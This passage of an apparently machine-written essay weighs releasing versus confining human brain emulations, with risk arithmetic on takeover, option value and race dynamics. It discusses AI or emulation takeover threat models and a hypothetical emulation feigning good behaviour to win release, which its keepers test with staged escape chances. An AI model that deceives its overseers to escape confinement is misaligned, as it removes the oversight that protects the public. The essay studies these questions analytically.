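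A ban on reckless changes is itself a control and would need enforcement. A small team able to stop everyone else would have much of the power of a singleton, so everybody's safety would depend on that team's character. Safe self-improvement would avoid both difficulties, but the author calls it very hard. The author also expects emulations to fall behind other AI by more than a constant factor. If emulations needed twice as much hardware as their rivals for the same work, people who trusted them could buy twice as much, but no fixed advantage in hardware would be enough if the gap kept growing. The author therefore sees a pause in more dangerous AI research as the easier path, since emulations could use the time to study safety at perhaps 100 times human speed.

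### Whether a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover

The argument for release depends on the assumption that a takeover by a human mind would be better than one by an AI. Davidson (2025) doubts this in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which compares an AI that seizes power for itself with a person or small group that uses AI to seize power. He does not discuss emulations, but a faithful emulation that took over would have the same evolved motives as any other human ruler.

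Davidson argues that people and AIs get their values differently. Selfishness and cruelty often helped people's ancestors, and people still benefit from bad behaviour in their own lifetimes. Developers can try to reward an AI only for good behaviour, and can watch it far more closely than a society can watch its members. The AI systems of early 2025 seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. If he is right, an artificial mind would have inherited something from human morality, contrary to premise 3.

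However, a mind that seizes power is unlikely to be typical of its kind, so even if AI systems are morally better than people on average, the ones that seize power could be worse than the people who do. Suppose scores for moral character follow a bell curve in both groups. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows what values future systems will have. If only minds scoring below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

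Davidson thinks this picture is too pessimistic about AI. Whether a mind seizes power depends partly on its aims, but more on its willingness to cooperate and respect the law. Training that fails to make an AI accept human control might still give it fairly good aims. A person who seized control of the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed and manipulative, and might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks less likely in an AI. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human ruler might make. A human ruler advised by AI could avoid them too, and perhaps a fast emulation could as well.

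Davidson also gives reasons on the other side. Some people do harm mainly to gain power or wealth, and might behave better once they securely had both. Future AI systems may get most of their training on automated tasks that reward success but not kindness, and might then fill the future with things no human would value. Davidson describes his note as rough and says he has less confidence in its methods and conclusions. Overall, he only leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

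Davidson assumes that a takeover has happened and compares how bad the results would be. He doesn't address which kind of mind is more likely to attempt one. A project could choose to emulate someone with little interest in power, and the emulation might never try to take over. His note therefore doesn't refute the argument for release, but it gives reason to doubt that a takeover by a released emulation would be less bad because the emulation was human.

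### A better risk can still be a bad one

An emulation could be safer than an unaligned AI and still not be safe. Suppose, with invented figures, that an unaligned AI would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and a released emulation a 20 per cent chance. With eight billion people alive, releasing the emulation would still mean an expected 1.6 billion deaths. If a confined emulation carried a 5 per cent risk and could do most of the same work, release would be very hard to defend.

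Comparing only the chance of extinction also leaves out worse outcomes. Suppose the emulation's 20 per cent consists of a 19 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a ruler who tortures people on a vast scale, while the AI's 50 per cent is all extinction. Anyone who thinks the torture more than 31 times as bad as extinction should then prefer the AI, because 0.19 + 0.01 × 31 = 0.50. Davidson's point about sadism and revenge matters most here, because even a small chance of deliberate cruelty can outweigh a large difference in the chance of extinction.

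Emulations could cause a catastrophe without malice. Scientific American notes that emulations might solve problems such as climate change faster than people can, but could also create new dangers. If nearly all of them lived in a few enormous cities, as Hanson predicts, a few large bombs could destroy almost the whole population. Decent values would not guarantee peace between those cities, any more than they have between countries.

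### Two dangerous transitions instead of one

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that emulation might only postpone the danger from AI. If emulations came first, the world would have to survive their arrival and might then have to survive the arrival of AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of that part of the book, he thinks emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition but is unsure about the total risk once a second transition is added. AI has advanced so far since the book was written that emulations could now come first only after a very long pause in AI development.

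Bostrom is also cautious about the usual reasons for calling emulations safer. People understand human behavior much better than they understand how altered emulations would behave. Human nature is also not obviously a good model for a powerful mind, since people are often not very nice. Emulations might arrive more slowly than AI, which would make the transition easier to manage but also more likely to leave several rival powers.

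The total risk is easy to calculate. Let a be the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives without emulations, e the chance that emulations cause one, and s the chance that AI causes one later, if the world survives the emulations. The combined risk of the two transitions is

e + (1 − e)s,

and it is greater than the single risk a whenever s > (a − e)/(1 − e).

Suppose that a is 30 per cent, e is 15 per cent and s is 20 per cent. Each of the two transitions is safer than the single one, but together they carry a risk of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 32 per cent. If emulations made the later arrival of AI much safer, reducing s to 10 per cent, the total would be about 24 per cent and having emulations first would be better. The table shows how safe the second transition has to be.

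| Risk from emulations (e) | Later risk from AI (s) at which the total reaches 30 per cent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 25% | 7% |

Bostrom gives several reasons why the second transition might be milder than a direct one. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. They might find the AI easier to control because its abilities were closer to their own. If they were smarter than biological people, they might design it better. Whoever led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing.

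People who are pessimistic about AI have more to gain from these advantages. Suppose that emulations cut the later risk from AI by a third and carry a 15 per cent risk of their own. The total risk would then fall from 60 to 49 per cent for someone who puts the direct risk from AI at 60 per cent, but rise to 32 per cent for someone who puts it at 30 per cent. Bostrom similarly thinks promoting emulation makes more sense for people who doubt that humans can solve the AI control problem.

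The attempt to reach emulation could also fail partway and produce neuromorphic AI. If there is an even chance of that, and neuromorphic AI carries a 40 per cent risk, the overall risk is about 32 per cent even with the favourable figure of 10 per cent for s, because half the time the project never produces the emulations that were supposed to help.

An uncontrolled release would weaken several of the reasons for expecting a milder second transition. The leading project would lose its head start once released emulations were working for its rivals. Some emulations would probably begin building AI, and they could do it much faster than biological researchers. Emulations that wanted to go slowly would have no way to make the others wait. If release raised s from 10 to 20 per cent in the example, the total would rise from 24 to 32 per cent, and having emulations first would have made the world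 less safe.

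## Whether it is permissible to keep emulations confined

People who think an uncontrolled release is too dangerous may still doubt that anyone has the right to prevent it. If an emulation is a person, keeping it in a sealed machine imprisons someone who has committed no crime. Anyone who confines, pauses, edits or deletes an emulation without its consent would then need as strong a justification as for doing the same to a human being. Pausing it would be like putting a healthy person into a coma, editing it like operating on someone's brain against their will, and deleting it like killing them.

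Backups weaken the last comparison. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that death is usually bad both because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. If a laboratory runs a copy for an hour and deletes it while another copy continues, the loss may be like an hour's amnesia. Deleting the only version of an emulation that has lived for years is much more like killing. A pause causes no pain, but the emulation could wake to find that ten years have passed and its parents have died.

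### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on emulations having moral status, which means their interests count for their own sake. Most people would base this on consciousness. *Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that a working emulation of a human brain need not be conscious unless functionalism is true. Functionalism is the theory that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites the contrary possibility that consciousness comes from the way neurons convert signals between electrical and chemical forms. An emulation that left out this chemistry might behave normally without being conscious.

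*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that physics may prevent anyone from copying a biological brain exactly or predicting everything it will do, whereas an operator can copy an emulation perfectly. If that difference matters morally, deleting an emulation might be less serious than killing a person, even if we never learn whether emulations are conscious. This would help defend a laboratory that deletes one copy and keeps another, but it would do little to justify causing pain, because keeping a backup does not relieve the copy that is suffering.

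Until these questions can be settled, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail, and an experimenter should give the emulation virtual painkillers or leave out its pain system. He told Live Science that people should likewise assume human emulations have rights, even if they doubt it.

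Someone who thinks this goes too far could still accept weaker protections, since it would be odd to protect a possible person less than a mouse. *The Interests of Digital Minds* notes that the United Kingdom requires a licence for every project that experiments on living vertebrates, including mice.

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent probability that a human-like emulation is conscious and has moral interests. On current evidence, they think it unreasonable to go below 1 per cent for interests comparable to a human's. Even 1 per cent matters when a project is large. In an illustrative story, copies of one emulation go through about 10 billion subjective years of testing. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this mistreats people, the expected mistreatment is 100 million years.

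The same calculation should include the danger to everyone else. If releasing an emulation had a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be eight million deaths. Expected harm is therefore a strong reason against a vast testing programme, but a much weaker one against confining one emulation in comfort. Many people would reject this method because they think a person has a right not to be locked up merely to reduce expected harm.

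### What making an emulation safe could do to it

In Bradley and Saad's story, a fictional company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma in 2080. It makes her from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. The company adjusts her by trial and error until she can think coherently, then tests and alters her until her goals suit humans. Bradley and Saad identify ten ways this process would probably wrong her.

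One concern is deception. Emma could behave well just to be released, as a prisoner might to get parole, whatever she plans to do afterwards. OpenMind therefore makes her believe that she has escaped, then offers her fake chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. If she makes the wrong choice, the company erases her memory, alters her and tries again. Bradley and Saad compare this to lying about military service to gain some benefit. Most people think such a lie is wrong even when it does little harm, and OpenMind deceives Emma about her whole world.

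A more honest project could tell an emulation beforehand that some of its experiences would be staged, much as patients in a drug trial know they may receive a placebo. The emulation still wouldn't know whether any particular chance to escape was real, so the test might keep some of its value. But the emulation might also spend years wondering whether its friends were real.

OpenMind can also be accused of destroying emulations, because it deletes many versions of Emma entirely. The company might plead self-defence, but some versions are too confused to threaten anybody. Deleting the competent ones resembles assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could cause a catastrophe. Keeping backups would help only if somebody eventually ran them. It would also be hard to decide when a changing mind had become a different person who needed her own backup.

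Emma also suffers. Her overseers make her feel fear or anxiety whenever she has a thought they don't want, until she stops having it. They stage betrayals and bereavements to see whether grief changes her goals. The company could watch for brain states that accompany pain in people, but Emma spends much of her training in states that no human brain has ever been in. The company also has a stronger incentive to prevent her from appearing to suffer than to prevent her suffering.

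Many of these wrongs come from reshaping Emma's mind and selling her labour. The table compares the other seven with a more modest project whose only aim is to keep an emulation secure.

| Wrong | What OpenMind does to Emma | Could a project confine an emulation without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Makes her for its own purposes, knowing what she will go through | Perhaps, if her life is likely to be good for her |
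| Brainwashing | Deletes her belief that humans should not dominate machines | Yes, if it lets her disagree |
| Surveillance | Monitors her thoughts without telling her | Partly; it could tell her, and check only her messages to the outside |
| Exploitation | Rents her out without pay | Perhaps, if she is paid and can refuse the work |
| Confinement | Blocks every attempt to leave | No |
| Stunting | Removes new abilities and limits her power to change her own values | Partly; it could restrict copying and speed but let her learn |
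| Disenfranchisement | Denies her votes, property and contracts | Partly; she could own property and go to court |

Bradley and Saad are more pessimistic about several of these remedies. They doubt, for instance, that pay could be fair when the worker cannot look for another employer or easily spend what she earns. They also warn that an emulation's mind might differ enough from a human one to suffer harms nobody has thought of.

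OpenMind could reply that Emma's life is good overall, and that she would otherwise never have existed. Bradley and Saad answer that a benefit doesn't cancel a wrong. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that helping a colleague get a large pay rise would not entitle him to steal $1,000 from her. Pleasure given to later copies of Emma also can't make up for what happened to those already deleted. OpenMind might also say that a rival would treat emulations worse, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they all fear.

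### Confining people who have done nothing wrong

Bradley and Saad say that imprisoning an innocent human is wrong however much freedom the prisoner has inside. Quarantine is an exception that most people accept. Health officials may confine a traveller who has done nothing wrong and may not even be infected, provided the danger is serious and milder measures would fail. They owe the traveller decent conditions, a way to challenge the decision, and release as soon as the danger has passed.

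An emulation might meet the first part of this standard, because a single escape could be irreversible and its keepers may have no milder measure that works. Most quarantines end when an infection would have shown itself, but no test can yet establish that an emulation is trustworthy, so its confinement could last indefinitely. Even a short confinement could be long for a fast emulation, since at 100 times human speed a two-week quarantine would last nearly four years for it.

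Indefinite quarantine has a human precedent. Mary Mallon, a cook in New York, carried typhoid without being ill. The authorities confined her in 1907 and released her three years later on condition that she give up cooking. She returned to cooking, more people fell ill, and she was confined again from 1915 until her death in 1938. Historians still argue about whether this was fair, partly because other healthy carriers remained free. The authorities were able to find Mallon and confine her again, but they might never recover all the copies of an emulation that broke its promise.

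Self-defence provides another precedent. Many people think it is permissible to restrain, or even kill, an attacker who is not to blame, such as someone who was secretly drugged. But the attack must be under way or about to happen, and the response must be no harsher than necessary. An emulation that is merely running on a server is not attacking anyone, so self-defence gives weak support to confining it for what it might do, and even less to deleting it.

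Bradley and Saad add that OpenMind can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it knowingly created. This seems right about the company, but the public did not create the danger. If a laboratory infected a volunteer with a new plague, the public could still insist on quarantine, and the laboratory would owe the volunteer a great deal for making it necessary. Similarly, the public might be entitled to keep Emma confined even if OpenMind had wronged her by creating her.

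### Agreement before the scan

A project could try to avoid the problem by scanning only people who had agreed to confinement. The emulation would wake up remembering that it had volunteered. People already make binding choices of this kind, such as when they spend a winter at an Antarctic station knowing that no plane can fetch them for months.

Whether the agreement binds the copy depends partly on whether the copy is the same person as the original. *Replication Ethics* notes that even a conscious emulation need not be. If the copy is a new person, the original has agreed to someone else's imprisonment, which nobody has the right to do. Chomanski thinks matters would be easier if scanning preserved identity, because people could then arrange protection for their emulated lives in advance.

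Even if an emulation is the same person who consented to confinement, that would not settle whether confining it is permissible. Volunteers in medical research may withdraw after signing a consent form, and courts will not enforce a contract to become a slave. For an emulation that runs faster than a human brain, the agreed terms would also have to be based on the time it experiences, not calendar time.

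*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed people who work on preserving bodies or brains in the hope of reviving them. One respondent argued that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. That might be true at first, but it is little evidence of how the emulation would feel after twenty years of confinement.

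Copying also raises the question of whether an emulation's copies inherit its agreement. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage would apply to every copy, and whether all copies would be guilty of what the original did. A legal system should answer these questions consistently. It would be unfair to hold a copy to the original's promises but deny it the original's savings on the grounds that it is a different person.

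A keeper could instead ask the emulation for its consent, but could also manipulate the answer. If an emulation would refuse confinement 19 times out of 20, depending on small differences in the conversation, a keeper who asked fresh copies and deleted each one that refused would have a 64 per cent chance of getting a yes within 20 attempts. A keeper who could edit the emulation might need fewer.

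Bradley and Saad object to engineered consent on several grounds. An emulation cannot consent beforehand to the process that will make it willing to consent. Its consent cannot be informed if its keepers systematically deceive it. The less a procedure benefits the person undergoing it, the stronger the evidence of consent should be, which is why doctors question people who offer a kidney to a stranger more closely than patients who need routine treatment. Emma could not rely on an original's agreement either, since she has thousands of originals.

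Prior consent would mean most if the emulation could later withdraw it. A project that couldn't safely release the emulation could still promise to stop its work, slow it down, move it to another keeper or pause it until release was safe. The volunteer could choose among these options before the scan, and the emulation could later change the choice. The project would have to honour a request to be paused even if the emulation was doing valuable work.

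### Why release would not make an emulation safe from people

Being at somebody else's mercy may be a greater threat to an emulation than confinement, which the moral argument for release treats as the main threat. Chomanski uses a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second is free to withhold it. An emulation needs a computer to exist, and whoever controls the computer can stop, change or copy the emulation and control everything it sees.

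Release removes this vulnerability only if the emulation gains secure control of its own hardware. Otherwise it has a new keeper, who may be worse than the last. If an emulation rents space on a private server, the server's owner could copy it and torture the copy without any outsider knowing, and the original might not know that the copy existed.

Emulations released without controls could become abusive owners of other emulations. An emulation with plenty of hardware could run copies of itself and force them to work, and if nobody else had any control over its machines, nobody could rescue the copies.

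Chomanski examines the creator's power with a thought experiment. A genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life, but will also implant a device that can change the child's moods, intelligence and personality, or kill the child. Only a man called Balthasar, who must decide whether to accept the offer, will control the device. He could accept if he and everyone around him could be relied on to act justly, but clearly not in a world of sadists. Chomanski argues that in the real world the answer depends on whether institutions give people like Balthasar strong enough reasons to behave well.

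He doubts that ordinary regulation would be enough, because regulators are as imperfect as the people they regulate. Companies could influence who gets licences to create emulations. Several studies have found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there is little solid evidence about how well ethics boards protect research subjects. Voters might not care enough about emulations to notice when the rules were failing.

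His alternative is competition among protection agencies and among governments. Emulations would earn money and hire the agencies, which would have a financial reason to look for abuse because every mistreated emulation would be a potential customer. Agencies might discover secret laboratories, perhaps from their electricity use. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, and governments would compete for their taxes.

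The plan depends on emulations having money. The copied lawyers in the earlier example had only $1,000 a year left after hardware and training costs, so the emulations that most need protection might be unable to afford it. Moving to a new host would not guarantee safety, because the old host could secretly keep a copy. An owner who controlled everything an emulation saw could also trick it into hiring an agency that did not exist.

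*FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a work of fiction, describes a partial remedy. A man called LoadBear requires anyone who runs copies of him to give each copy uncensored access to at least one outside body from a list that includes the Government of Canada. Secret hosting is dangerous in the story because the host would eventually have to delete LoadBear to keep the secret. Outside contact would help most if the outside body expected to hear from each emulation and could inspect the server if one failed to make contact.

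### Protection without uncontrolled release

An emulation could have many of a person's legal rights without being free to copy itself at will. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say that some digital minds may have a claim to moral or political status, but that simply applying current human norms to them would not always be right. For example, human societies can let people decide how many children to have partly because populations grow slowly, whereas an emulation might make a thousand adult copies of itself in an afternoon.

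Voting raises the same problem. Sandberg points out that a candidate could gain votes by making copies. One solution would be to divide a single vote among all the copies of one original. Each of a thousand copies would then have a thousandth of a vote, although most of them had no say in how many others there would be. Licensing each copy in advance would be fairer, because every emulation that existed could have full rights. Limits on copying would still restrict an emulation's freedom, but far less than confining it would.

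Protected hosting would deal with the danger from owners. Chomanski quotes Sandberg's proposal that emulations should have strict privacy and legal protection or ownership of their hardware, which is in a sense their body. Encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help enforce this. Gizmodo reports that Sandberg also asks whether an emulation has a right to run at human speed, so that it can take part properly in society.

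Complete privacy would also shut out supervisors. One compromise would be to split the encryption key between the host and an independent guardian, so that neither could open or edit the emulation alone. The emulation could also choose among several approved hosts and guardians. It would remain confined, but by Vrousalis's definition it would be less vulnerable, because no single host or guardian would control everything it needed.

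Some emulations could not use such choices. Sandberg warns that the first scans may produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would have a duty to look after. These emulations might be unable to express their wishes, and it is unclear whether a laboratory could permissibly store them while it tried to make a better version. Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of emulated animals and keep part of any damages. The same rule could protect brain-damaged human emulations. It would give outsiders a financial reason to look for abuse, though Chomanski admits that it would also give them a reason to want abuse to happen.

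The remaining option is not to create emulations that would have to be confined. Inverse quotes Sandberg as saying, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." Bradley and Saad suggest a global moratorium on emulations and on AI systems more advanced than today's until there is an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment, though they admit this may be unrealistic. A milder measure would be to tax owners more the stronger the signs that a system has moral status, and the worse their treatment of it would be if it does. If each factor were scored from 0 to 1 and the scores multiplied, the owner of an emulation that scored 0.8 for moral status and 0.5 for mistreatment would pay 40 per cent of the full tax.

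A laboratory that expects to confine an emulation indefinitely has a strong reason not to create it, unless the emulation's work could prevent some great harm. Confinement may wrong the emulation every day, while not creating it wrongs nobody who exists. The objection is that other people might create emulations anyway. Chomanski thinks a ban could create a black market run by the least scrupulous, and forgo whatever good emulations could do. If an illicit group did create an emulation, the authorities who found it would have to protect both the emulation from its makers and the public from the emulation. They could reasonably quarantine it at first, but they would owe it good conditions, an independent advocate and regular reviews of whether it still needed to be confined.

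## The argument that later generations could decide better

Reviewing an emulation's confinement every few years makes sense only if later reviewers will know more than the people who first confined it. Many people expect later generations to know more about emulations, and perhaps about right and wrong too. Some of them would release emulations now, because they expect the emulations and their successors to become wiser than we are and able to correct our mistakes. Others would keep emulations confined for now, so that later people can decide about release with better evidence.

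Whether people today release emulations or wait, they leave a decision to somebody else. If they release them, the emulations that go on to prosper will decide, and if they wait, the decision will be made by whoever controls the confined emulations by then, such as a government, a company or an international body.

### The comparison with children

A supporter of connectomics, commenting on the essay that calls emulation research harmful, compared creating artificial minds to leaving the world to later generations. The supporter imagines a universe in which superintelligent AI is impossible and nothing else threatens human survival. People there would still leave the world to descendants whose choices they could not predict. They would try to prevent the problems they could foresee, but nobody would say they had failed because they could not prove what their descendants would value. Things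 might go well if the descendants had good dispositions and could cooperate. The supporter thinks people should judge an artificial mind the same way, and not call it a failure merely because its builders cannot predict its decisions.

The essay's author replies that people can trust their descendants' values because the descendants are human, and that designing a new kind of mind with good values is a different problem. The two were arguing about AI, but the reply supports the case for releasing a faithful emulation, whose mind is as human as any child's. It gives little support to releasing an emulation whose builders filled gaps in it by training, or successors that have been edited many times.

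Even for a faithful emulation, the comparison leaves out much of what makes it safe to hand power to children. Children take about two decades to grow up, and adults hold nearly all the power during that time. They have many different parents, so one family's fanaticism seldom spreads to everyone. Each generation also dies, which frees its offices and property for others. A released emulation is an adult from the start, its copies may make up a large part of the population, and it does not have to die.

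The gap widens faster if emulations run faster than humans. If a generation is 25 years, emulations running at 100 times human speed live through four generations each calendar year. Ten years after the release, biological people would be dealing with minds that had been through a thousand years of further history, about as much as separates us from the eleventh century. Human parents usually live to see only two or three generations of change, and they can argue with their grandchildren because both think at the same speed.

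The best evidence for optimism is that later generations have sometimes judged better than earlier ones. Slavery was once legal in much of the world, and countries have since abolished it in law. But greater knowledge alone might not have been enough, since abolition took revolts, wars and long campaigns by people whom slaveholders could not entirely silence.

### What the later deciders would need

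Emulations can correct a mistaken release only if those later in charge still care about the right things and can change course. They must also not have gained their position through traits that corrupt the decision.

Knowledge does not guarantee the first of these. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* imagines machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and might reflect for a long time before starting, but only about whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Humans could also reach terrible conclusions after careful thought. The commenter suggests that they might accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits, or approve of severe punishment for people with unusual beliefs. On this view, keeping options open works best for someone who will make the later choice themselves, and even they may have become selfish or corrupt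 by then.

Emulations might be unable to undo an uncontrolled release even if they badly wanted to, because they would have to find every hidden copy. If there were 1,000 hidden copies and they had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, their chance of finding them all would be about one in 23,000.

The third condition is hard to meet because competition favours the emulations that copy themselves most. The lines that had gained most from copying would then decide whether to limit it. Economists who study conservation do not usually face this problem, because felling a forest does not determine who the next generation will be in the way that releasing emulations largely does. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) can therefore treat uncertainty about what people will want in future as a reason to conserve the environment.

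Philosophers have debated a similar argument about human survival. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that if people are deeply unsure what they should ultimately aim for, they should preserve and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. William MacAskill suggested in 2014 that if humanity survives, it can always choose to die out later. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value* (Rozendal, 2019) objects that having that choice is valuable only if later people are able and motivated to change course. The table applies this objection to a release of emulations that has gone badly.

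| | Later emulations want to put things right | They do not want to |
|---|---|---|
| They are able to | They can correct the mistake, but with such emulations in charge things would seldom have gone badly | The harm continues because those in power accept it |
| They are unable to | They regret the release and cannot undo it | The harm continues and nobody tries to stop it |

The top-left cell is the important one, and it is also where correction is least likely to be needed. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* quotes Lukas Gloor, who writes that if modest and thoughtful altruists end up in control, people will already have avoided most bad futures. He expects most of the suffering to come from futures in which something unexpectedly passes a point of no return.

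A calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a release has a 90 per cent chance of going well, which is worth 100, and a 10 per cent chance of going badly, which is worth −400. Its expected value is

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

If later emulations could bring a fraction c of the bad outcomes back to zero, the release would be worth 50 + 40c. If emulations able and willing to correct mistakes were in charge in 95 per cent of the good outcomes but only 10 per cent of the bad ones, they would be in charge in 86.5 per cent of all outcomes but would add only 4 to the value of the release.

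Gloor and Rozendal both allow that being able to choose later has some value. Even wise and well-meaning people can discover facts that change their view of what is dangerous, and they might then avert a disaster nobody had foreseen. This would make a release by such people somewhat safer, but not a release where nobody knows whether such people will stay in charge.

### Wei Dai's doubts about reflection

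In 2025 Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about philosophy and AI, responded to the post that proposed aligning AI by emulating people. Dai doubted that emulations would necessarily work out what they should value. People have emotions, drives and moral intuitions that often conflict, and there may be facts about the right way to turn these into consistent preferences. A faithful emulation might lack the philosophical ability to discover such facts, as its original did, or the interest to look for them. More time to think would not necessarily help with either problem.

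The post's author thinks there are probably no such facts, and that people can only reflect until they make up their minds. The author isn't sure that reflection would always lead the same person to the same values, and guesses that the result depends on the person's surroundings. If so, the conditions in which emulations reflect matter a great deal. A population struggling to pay for hardware might reach different conclusions from the same people living in comfort, without either group simply being wiser.

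Dai objected to basing a safety plan on a philosophical claim that experts are unlikely to settle in time. The author replied that the plan does not depend on that claim. Some emulations might work out their values, and others might at least work out how to build an AI that could do it for them. They would have plenty of time once the immediate danger from AI had passed. If nobody could do either, no other plan would be likely to succeed. The author added that many people already live without knowing exactly what they should want.

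Dai argues that confused people today have only limited power to do harm, while an emulation might one day control the resources of whole stars or galaxies. He fears that some emulations would do terrible things with those resources, and that others would fail to do most of the good they could.

The author shares the first fear, but thinks an effective government of emulations could prevent such cruelty. They admit this would be a serious challenge, since emulations could commit abuses on a far larger scale than people, though they might also be easier to watch. The author worries less about waste. They would accept losing 10 or 20 per cent of what humanity could achieve, and told Dai, "I'm trying not to die here." Most of what they want also has diminishing returns, so a second galaxy would add much less than the first.

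The answer about waste is reasonable if the alternative is extinction, since people who waste a fifth of the future still have the rest. But *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues against making the prevention of existential catastrophe the only priority, because people can greatly affect the long-term future in other ways. Cruelty, unlike waste, can make the future worse than no future at all, and an uncontrolled release provides no government to prevent it.

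Dai would prefer to pause AI for at least several decades while people learn how to make reliable progress in philosophy and perhaps become more intelligent. He would try to build an AI to help with the remaining questions only after that. He finds emulating carefully selected people somewhat acceptable but much more frightening, partly because power corrupts. The author would welcome a long pause but does not expect one to last, because enforcement gets harder as computers get cheaper.

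### What economists mean by option value

The case for waiting starts from work on conservation. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers irreversible development whose consequences become clearer with time. People who leave a wild valley alone can still dam it later, but they cannot get the valley back once they flood it. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, so delay has this value only if people can learn something in the meantime.

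Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea with a two-period model, which applies to emulations if we replace development with release. Let B be the benefit of having the emulations at large during the first period. In the second period, release turns out to be worth G with probability p, or −H with probability 1 − p. Anyone who waits learns which value is correct before deciding.

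| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now | B + pG − (1 − p)H |
| Wait, then decide with full information | pG |
| Wait, then decide without new information | pG − (1 − p)H, or zero if that is negative |

The quasi-option value is the second row minus the third. With p at 90 per cent, G at 100 and H at 400, it is 90 − 50 = 40. Waiting is therefore better unless the first period's benefit, B, is greater than 40.

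Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct a misunderstanding. The quasi-option value cannot be negative, so anyone who ignores the chance to learn will tend to act too soon. But acting now can still be right if the immediate benefit is large enough. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility lowers a project's benefits but does not rule the project out.

Some things can be learned only by acting. Biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without felling the forest, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the chance to learn is a reason for some development in the oil case.

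Emulations raise both kinds of question. Testers can learn much from a confined emulation by restarting it from saved states, but they may never learn how it would behave if it knew that nobody could stop it. Supporters of release could therefore compare a first release to an exploratory well. The comparison works only for a trial that people can end, such as letting a hundred emulations do ordinary jobs on hardware that their supervisors can switch off, because an uncontrolled release risks the entire loss that the trial is meant to measure. Fisher and Hanemann add that the right amount of development depends on how much information each step provides. If a small trial answers most of the questions, there is little reason to begin with a large one.

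### Waiting for a test while a rival may act

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the emulation is trustworthy, and the project releases only an emulation that passes. In the earlier example, there is an 81 per cent chance that the emulation is trustworthy and passes, and a 1 per cent chance that it is untrustworthy and passes. If continued confinement counts as zero, waiting for the test is worth

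0.81 × 100 − 0.01 × 400 = 77,

compared with 50 for releasing the emulation now. The chance of a bad release falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. The price is a 9 per cent chance of keeping a trustworthy emulation confined, which may be a serious wrong to that emulation and would lower the figure of 77 somewhat.

Later correction would make both releasing now and waiting more valuable. If emulations could reverse a fraction c of bad releases, releasing now would be worth 50 + 40c and waiting 77 + 4c, so releasing now would be better only if c were above 75 per cent.

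The danger of waiting is that somebody else may release an emulation first. Suppose a rival does so with probability r before the test is ready, and that this outcome is worth −200 because the rival is careless. Waiting is better when

77(1 − r) − 200r > 50,

which means that r must be below 27/277, or about 10 per cent. A more accurate test justifies accepting a greater risk from rivals, but not a much greater one.

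| How often the test is right | Value of waiting if no rival acts | Waiting is better if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 64 | 5% |
| 90% | 77 | 10% |
| 100% | 90 | 14% |

The risk also grows with the length of the wait. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that a rival will act, the total risk is about 9 per cent after three years and 11 per cent after four. It would be worth spending three years on a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, but not four. Falling computer prices would shorten the acceptable wait, since more groups could afford to run emulations each year.

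These limits depend on two assumptions that a laboratory in a hurry might not examine. The first is that the rival is much more dangerous than the laboratory. Waiting would be better for any r below 21 per cent if the rival's release were worth −50, and for any r below 100 per cent if it were worth 50, the same as the laboratory's own. The second is that releasing first would stop the rival. If the rival's emulations would do the same damage either way, the laboratory gains nothing by hurrying.

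The rival may be making the same calculation. Two laboratories could each prefer to wait but release their emulations because each thinks the other has a 20 per cent chance of going first. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, warn that a race to build superintelligent AI could make developers less willing to accept delays for installing and testing controls. An agreement between the laboratories could make waiting the better choice for both, even if the test does not improve. Waiting is worth only about 22 when the risk from the rival is 20 per cent, but about 63 if inspections cut that risk to 5 per cent.

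### A wait of thousands of years

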